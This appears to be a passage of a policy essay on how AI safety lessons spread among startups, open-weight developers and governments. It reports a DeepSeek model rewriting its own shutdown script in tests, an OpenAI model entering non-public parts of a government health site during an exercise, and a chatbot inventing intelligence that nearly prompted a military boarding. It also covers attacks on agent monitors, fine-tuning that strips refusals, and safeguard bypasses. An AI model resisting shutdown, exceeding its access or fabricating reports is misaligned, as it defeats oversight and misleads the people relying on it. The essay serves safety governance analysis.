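Using outside specialists avoids the problem of rivals seeing one another's secrets. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Much like a nuclear inspector, the visitor sees the equipment in use instead of reading a policy about it. Such a person could take the skill, if not the details, from one company to the next. But a few specialists cannot visit hundreds of startups, and at present they visit only companies that invite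 them. Irregular's incidents also show that an outside tester can cause an accident.

### The startups' objection

Startups have reason to be suspicious of rules modelled on the practice of large companies. If complying with a safety law cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $500 million, but half the revenue of one with sales of $10 million. A large company could therefore support a costly rule and gain from it, even if the rule did nothing for safety. Large firms have also influenced the laws. California and New York require frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, a format that leading developers began to adopt voluntarily in 2023.

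The history of California's SB 53 does not fit well with the idea that large AI companies wanted a law to keep rivals out, because the law exempts nearly all of those rivals. In 2024 the state's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required testing and a means of shutting models down. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had opposed that bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Legislators working on SB 53, its successor, added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups, according to a California Assembly analysis, and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York then adopted the same figure.

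That exemption spares startups the cost, but it leaves the least experienced developers with the least supervision, much like Wood River Junction in its first months. The threshold makes sense for companies that train small models, which can do less harm, but less sense for a startup that rents one of the strongest models available and gives it access to customers' systems. The computing that startup has used for training does not measure what its agents can do.

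Startups' objections are strongest against duties with a high fixed cost, such as audits and long published frameworks, and much weaker against reporting. A small company could fill in California's four-item form in about an hour. If it received full accounts of other developers' incidents, with the names removed, it would only have to read them.

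## Developers who release and modify open AI models

A student can download an open-weight model, train it further at home and post the result under a nickname. Unlike even a small startup, he may have no office to which somebody could send an accident report. He also needs no employer, licence or regulator's approval, so none of the channels that brought lessons to nuclear operators reaches him.

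The companies that publish weights are easier to reach. Most of the capable open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

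Many more people modify open models than release them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on their own examples. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 modified versions of four small models on Hugging Face. Hosting sites like Hugging Face are among the few places where a warning could reach people nobody else knows about.

### What a download tells its user

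Most models on Hugging Face come with a model card, a page that describes what the model does and how its developer tested it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models as of January 2026. All but two had a card. About 75 per cent included safety information, and 21 per cent had an acceptable use policy.

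The 75 per cent figure makes the developers' safety reporting look better than it is. The researchers searched the cards for safety-related keywords, and the passages they found were often general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. These disclaimers don't describe the tests or the failures they revealed, so a newcomer has nothing to check. Hugging Face's template has a section on risks and limitations, but developers can leave it out.

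The researchers found almost no link between a model's popularity and how thorough its card was, but the developer mattered more. Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba, whose Qwen models made up 19 per cent of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy, but the Qwen cards don't mention it.

Cards also seldom explain where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train a new model partly on the output of another, and the new model can pick up the original's behaviour. If somebody finds a fault in the original, people using the new model have no way of knowing that the finding may concern them. They could miss its relevance even without the overconfidence that misled the staff at the American chemical factory.

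Some developers publish much more than a model card. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, explains how the company tested its open model Inkling. Four outside organisations examined the model before release, one for hacking and weapons knowledge and another for signs of scheming or sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the model to bring out the worst it could do, since somebody else might do the same after release.

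Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

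Test results can also come from a safer product than the one people download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can put filters around it, but people who download the weights don't get those filters. DeepSeek commissioned the Chinese organisation Concordia AI to assess one of its models (程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026). Concordia found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of tests with the filters on and 40 per cent with them off (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The second figure is the relevant one for someone running the model at home.

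### Safeguards after further training

Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests, and the released weights retain this training. But further training can weaken it, even unintentionally. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) cites several studies in which training on seemingly harmless examples had this effect. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about insurance could therefore make the model less cautious without noticing, because it would probably test only the answers about insurance.

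Other people remove the safeguards on purpose and publish the modified models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, trained refusals are often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

Nobody seems to have measured how many modified versions keep the original safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* comes closest. It narrowed the 2,700 versions to about 1,300 with a keyword search, used an AI model to score their documentation, and tested 14 models from two families. It selected the 14 by hand and deliberately included unsafe ones, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate for the rest.

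Even a version that keeps all its original safeguards may offer little protection, because those safeguards may have been weak to begin with. *GR-SAP* (2026) put requests from four safety tests to four open models. An automated judge rated an average of 0.6 per cent of OLMo2's answers as harmful, compared with 37 per cent of those from Mistral's model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Factory-made rocket motors protected buyers who had never heard of the earlier accidents. The closest counterpart in AI is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge for people who download it to unlock by mistake.

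In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. The filter first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90 per cent contained too few of them to need further review. In the strict version, the researchers removed all the other documents. In the milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9 to 5 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

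The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in general knowledge and reasoning. They did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. Similar training had defeated earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Harmless further training did not weaken the protection either, although it quickly disabled a safeguard added to another model after training. Resistance to harmless training matters for inexperienced developers, who are more likely to break a safeguard by accident than on purpose.

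The protection has limits. The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the researchers used in trying to undo it, so a determined group could presumably train on more data than they did. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, though a person who already has the information gains less from a model. A second safeguard helped with this problem, but no defence held when the researchers combined two kinds of attack. The tests also measured factual knowledge in small models, and a much stronger model might deduce some of what the filter removed.

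Companies have since tried filtering on far larger models, mostly to limit hacking. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions (Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). If the score is the share of tasks completed, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still completed about four in five tasks and scored higher than its predecessor. In November, Tencent filtered out material on subjects such as writing exploits when training its open model Hy4, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026).

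Hacking ability is probably harder to leave out of a model than facts about viruses, because it depends on general programming skill, which customers want and Moonshot deliberately kept.

### Why a model is not a rocket motor

A hobbyist needs only a computer, which he can rent, to alter an AI model, and the people harmed may be strangers. He can also upload the altered model for thousands of others to use. Rebuilding a factory-made motor is difficult, and trying to do so mainly endangers the hobbyist and people nearby.

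Customers' motives differ too. Teenagers bought factory-made motors because they were cheap and worked better than their own. But a model that knows little about hacking is less useful to some legitimate customers, such as people who test their own company's security, and they can download a rival's model that knows more. Filtering therefore does more to protect careless developers than to restrain determined ones, and it doesn't restrain anyone who can get an equally strong unfiltered model.

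### Safe defaults in tools and on hosting sites

Beginners usually fine-tune models with ready-made software, and many will keep its default settings. Its makers could choose defaults that protect people who don't know that fine-tuning weakens safeguards. *GR-SAP* describes one way to do this, in which the original model generates examples of safe answers to include in the new training data. Preparing the examples took about 13 minutes on one high-end processor, and developers can reuse them for later projects. That is quick enough for a tool to do automatically, though anyone who wanted to remove the safeguards could switch the feature off.

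Hosts could also ask people who upload models for more information about them. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for each model that records which earlier models it was built from, how its developer trained its safety behaviour and its test results. Hugging Face could make such a card compulsory, at least for popular models. Some small developers would probably fill it in carelessly or move to another site.

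Many uploads already carry a tag that names the original model. If somebody found a serious fault in that model, the host could put a warning on the page of every tagged descendant. This would resemble Estes's recall of its faulty rocket kit. However, the host could not take back copies people had already downloaded, and the warning would reach only those who returned to the page.

Developers can also add a filter that is separate from the main model. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. It can replace some of the protection that a hosted service provides, but only if the person running the main model installs it.

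### Deciding which weights to publish

Because a company can't recall a model's weights once they are published, its most important safety decision is whether to publish them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws and at first gave only selected security partners access. The restriction did not last long, and in late September Anthropic published a report calling the model a major risk because anyone could download it (*Media Monitor* (2026)).

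DeepSeek published a more formal policy on 3 December 2026. It plans to test every model it might release, without the filters of its hosted service, for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best existing open model needs only routine checks, while one that matches or beats it needs further analysis. If a model matches the best closed models in any of these areas, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin.

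These details come from *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) by the Chinese news site 观察者网. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and had to rely on copies that readers had saved. The removal doesn't show that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy, but a newcomer wanting to copy it would have had about a day to find the original.

Thinking Machines Lab also compared Inkling with existing models and concluded that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond what other open models already posed. This is a reasonable test, since withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But under this test, one careless release can lower the standard for every later developer.

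### How the law treats open models

The EU's AI Act imposes fewer duties on developers who publish their models. Normally, the developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The act waives both duties for models released under a free and open-source licence if their weights and information on their design and use are public. The waiver does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. Lawmakers may have expected users to find the information they need in public, but Chae's survey suggests that the safety tests are often missing.

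The EU AI Act's duties for model developers do not apply to most people who fine-tune models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The amount of computing is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's safety. Even the long attempts to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 1/1,800 of the computing that trained the original model.

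California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply the same size threshold whether or not a developer publishes its model's weights, so a company that releases a very large open model has the same duties as developers of closed models. The incident-reporting rules work poorly for open models because a developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also found significant gaps in the European rules. The White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk reportedly don't cover open models so far.

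A developer can try to set conditions in a licence, but 61 per cent of the models in Chae's sample had permissive licences, which allow almost any use. The researchers doubt that a separate usage policy would hold up in court against such a licence, and a developer would rarely find out who had broken the policy.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open models argue that openness makes AI safer, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a good example for their case. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the passwords and other credentials in the logs from leaving the company. SC Media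 reports that the analysis covered more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and that Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks, and investigators need a model that will handle attack code. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because extortionists can change their methods in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

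Openness also lets outsiders look for faults without the developer's permission. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release. Such tests can also calm fears. American and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it on 20 on average (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). That result may not have stayed reassuring for long. In August Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading closed models on a different test, finding known software flaws.

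Outsiders can sometimes repair an open model too. In October the company Hirundo reported that the security of code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder varied with the client named in the instructions. Another company, Interpretic AI, measured how often a Qwen model censored its answers to political questions in Chinese. Each company released a modified version of the model it had tested. With a closed model, they could only have reported the fault and waited for the developer to correct it. Both companies had an interest in finding something to fix, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication by 1 November.

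Safety methods can also spread through open release. O'Brien and colleagues published their code for filtering training data, along with the data and their models, so a newcomer can copy the method and check the results. Several large developers had mentioned filtering their training data by 2025, but the researchers found that none gave precise details of what it had removed or how well the filtering had worked. Thinking Machines Lab says that without strong open models, skill in training and running AI could become concentrated in a few companies. People outside those companies would then have to learn from system cards what they could otherwise learn by practice.

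The usual reply, and a strong one, is that closed models are easier to correct. Closed models have many faults, and the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of models from xAI and Google. But the developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once and invite outside testers without publishing the weights.

Most open developers also keep their training data and code private, so outsiders can find out what a model does but often not why. To avoid repeating incidents that happened during training, newcomers would need a record of them, which published weights do not include. When outsiders find and repair a fault, as Hirundo did, developers who have already downloaded the original keep using it unless someone tells them about the new version.

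## States building their own advanced AI

A government that wants advanced AI can download an open-weight model, buy a service from a company or pay for a model of its own. The strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, but Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Sakana AI in Japan and G42 in the United Arab Emirates also build models. A state without a developer can still be a new entrant, because its armed forces and intelligence agencies take on a new hazard as soon as they start relying on someone else's model.

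In spring 2026, during the US-Iran conflict, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrote that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless, and the military called off the operation. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, takes this account from a CNN story based on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment.

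American forces had plenty of experience checking intelligence, but much less with intelligence that a chatbot had made up. Other armed forces could learn from this near miss to check an AI-written report against its sources before acting on it. But the near miss became public only months later, because people had talked to journalists.

### Public bodies that test models

A government can test a model before relying on it if its staff know how. Public testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped the word "safety" in December 2025, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety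 Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for outside evaluators on how to choose tests, compare results, keep records and bring out a model's full capabilities. Startups cannot learn the last of these from METR's sample framework. The document is public, so Chinese testers can read it too.

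Members have also written shorter papers, some of which suit newcomers. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to first settle which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole AI system, not only the model inside it, which matters most to a state that buys its AI.

All this work concerns testing. UK AISI doesn't describe any duty for members to share what they learn from accidents. Membership also doesn't show that a body can test the strongest models. American testers can assess Chinese open-weight models on their own, but they need the developer's help to assess closed ones. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) says the American government only encourages companies to give it access. Chinese testers are at a greater disadvantage because the leading American models are closed.

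### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York. The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Later that week, at the White House, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for these notifications and to hold regular talks on AI. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

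Huxiu's commentator suspects that the near miss with the cargo ship led to the channel, because CNN published its story two days before the New York meeting. The timing is weak evidence, since Bessent had already discussed AI talks with China in May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. But American officials had presumably known about the ship since the spring, so the near miss may still have contributed.

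EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

The threshold will be hard to set. Huxiu cites a British organisation, CLTR, that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August, 306 of them in July. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses a different definition, counted only 362 AI incidents in all of 2025. A channel that carried every case CLTR recorded would have had about ten alerts a day in July, and its readers would soon have stopped paying attention. A threshold based on deaths, however, would have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody. According to Huxiu, the two governments also have not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious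 threat.

The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up in 1987 under an agreement with the Soviet Union. It exchanges messages with its Russian counterpart day and night, mostly notices required by arms control treaties. Al-Sayed points out that each government controls its own nuclear weapons and so knows what to report, whereas the most advanced AI is developed by companies. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics site during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the site had been Chinese, Washington could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI noticed the intrusion and reported it to the US government.

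In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese specialists warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A quick alert that a company's AI agent had escaped might stop them from retaliating.

However, an alert would not explain why the agent escaped. It has to arrive within minutes, while OpenAI's investigators needed weeks to explain even part of the attack on Hugging Face. To learn from an incident, the other country would need a second message explaining the causes, which the published terms do not require. The terms do not strictly require the alert either. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification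 and treats it as a voluntary measure to build confidence.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The rule would not have prevented the near miss with the cargo ship, because humans were already involved and were preparing to board it based on a false report.

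### Declarations and planned standards

On 9 November 2026 six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent joined the discussions but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Of the ten companies that signed, all but Mistral and Cohere have their headquarters in countries that did not.

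The signers of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promised to work towards common methods of testing and managing risk. The text calls for "tangible and immediate results" on incident reporting, among other things, and President Macron said the participants had committed to sharing alerts about serious incidents. But the declaration has no deadlines and no penalty for companies that fail to report incidents, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacked enforcement power.

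In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Neither appeal requires anyone to report an accident. A global framework could, but only for the countries that accepted it.

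China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could bind developers that the Western declarations don't cover. They could also help foreigners if China published the reasons for each rule alongside them, since rules often reflect lessons from earlier accidents. But the plan does not commit China to sharing accident findings with other countries.

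The EU AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents to the AI Office is still the strongest reporting duty, but the act doesn't require the office to share the reports with developers in China or the United States.

### What the trade disputes restrict

American and Chinese officials kept their main technology disputes out of the talks about incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the September meeting in New York did not cover chip export controls. This probably made the channel possible, because neither side had to settle those disputes first. The disputes have continued, and on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

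Developers subject to chip controls can still read accident reports, but the controls can indirectly reduce safety work because testing and investigation also need computing power. A Chinese developer that is short of chips might well use what it has for training.

China's draft export controls come closer to restricting knowledge. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so published safety papers should be exempt. But a Chinese engineer might need permission to show foreign colleagues why an unreleased model had misbehaved, if the explanation revealed how the company had trained it. Tacit knowledge usually spreads through that kind of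 personal contact, so the controls could block the most useful exchanges even though they don't mention safety.

The third dispute is about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

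If Anthropic found that one of its models deceived users in some situation, a developer that had trained on that model's answers would need to know, because its own model might do the same. But a company accused of copying has a reason to hide which model it learned from, and the accuser has little wish to help. The dispute also gives American companies a reason to show outsiders less of their models' written reasoning, which competitors can train on but which outside safety researchers use to find out why a model misbehaved.

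The three disputes make sharing safety findings riskier for the people involved, even though none of the disputes bans it. An engineer must first work out whether it is legal to talk to a foreign rival.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. It also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

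The companies responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

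Secrecy is easier to justify for weaknesses in codes than it was for criticality accidents. Knowing that tanks should be narrow doesn't help anyone carry out an attack, whereas a full description of a code's weakness may be most of what an attacker needs, so some delay in publishing it is sensible. But people in every country may rely on the same code, and they won't know to replace it until somebody tells them. The NSA is also a poor choice to decide alone what gets disclosed. It protects American communications but breaks foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that foreigners have not repaired.

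The companies could release such findings in stages, first telling the people who maintain the affected systems, including those abroad, then advising everyone to switch to a safer code, and finally publishing the details. Even the advice to switch would hint at where to look, so the stages would have to follow one another fairly quickly.

A pause in research is harder to defend than a delay in publication. AISI estimates that in July the leading open models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If the gap in cryptography is similar, others could soon find the same weaknesses. A few months might be enough to protect the most important systems, but only if the companies kept looking for weaknesses and told the maintainers what they found.

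### Which safety methods could rivals share?

A government deciding which AI safety methods to share needs to ask whether the information would help a rival build a stronger model or get past the government's own defences. Nuclear officials faced much the same question about sharing safety advice.

Many lessons from accidents pass this test. The precautions a developer can learn from the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, do not reveal how OpenAI trains its models. Filtering dangerous material out of training data also passes, because it makes a model less capable in the filtered subject.

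Tests for dangerous capabilities can be shared only in part. Canada's institute argued in 2026 that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material. According to UK AISI, this includes data sets on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, and details of how to get round a model's safeguards. Developers could train a model on published questions, which would make its score meaningless, and attackers could use the sensitive material. Advice on bringing out a model's full capabilities is harder to separate into open and sensitive parts, because a technique that reveals how well a model can hack in a test may also make it better at hacking in use.

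Methods for making a model follow its operator's intentions are the hardest to share safely. They could prevent accidents, but they would also make the model more useful to an army. The best-known example is training from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop and which also helped turn language models into popular products. The graphite piles posed a similar problem, because advice that prevented a fire would also have kept a plutonium reactor running.

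Sharing such a method makes more sense if the rival would go ahead without it. Lonergan reports that AI is central to China's latest five-year plan, and American officials describe AI development as a race they must win. Unreliable models seem unlikely to make either country stop. Withholding a safety method would then mainly cause more accidents, some of which could affect the other country's computers. This argument is weaker for methods that greatly increase a model's military value, and an outsider may be unable to identify those methods in advance.

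A government can share some of what it knows about monitoring AI agents. It could explain that a second model should monitor an agent's actions and that the agent must not be able to switch the monitor off, but it would be unwise to reveal exactly what its own monitor checks for.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder them (EconoTimes). Another obstacle is the assumption that lessons will pass only from the United States to other countries. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its best practices in place and "roll those out to the world". Yet an American developer could use the Chinese findings from Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek's model with and without filters.

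### Will armed forces share anything?

A sceptic would say that military programmes will share nothing, whatever civilian officials agree, because details of an AI accident could reveal what a force is watching, which model it uses and how quickly it acts. Even American companies with no military secrets to protect find such openness difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

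Rival states do share some military information. The United States and Russia have exchanged notices about their nuclear forces through their risk reduction centres for decades. But a treaty specifies what those notices contain, and each side gets the same kind of information in return. The notices also mostly report deliberate actions. An army that explains a mistake embarrasses itself and may get nothing back. American and Russian specialists could reconstruct the criticality accidents at Mayak only after the Cold War had ended.

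Armed forces will therefore probably send warnings when silence might start a war, but keep secret what caused the failure. They could release more with little risk. The Pentagon, for example, could withhold the names of the ship, the command and the model, and still tell other armed forces that a chatbot had invented a cargo and that nobody had checked the report against its sources until an operation was under way.
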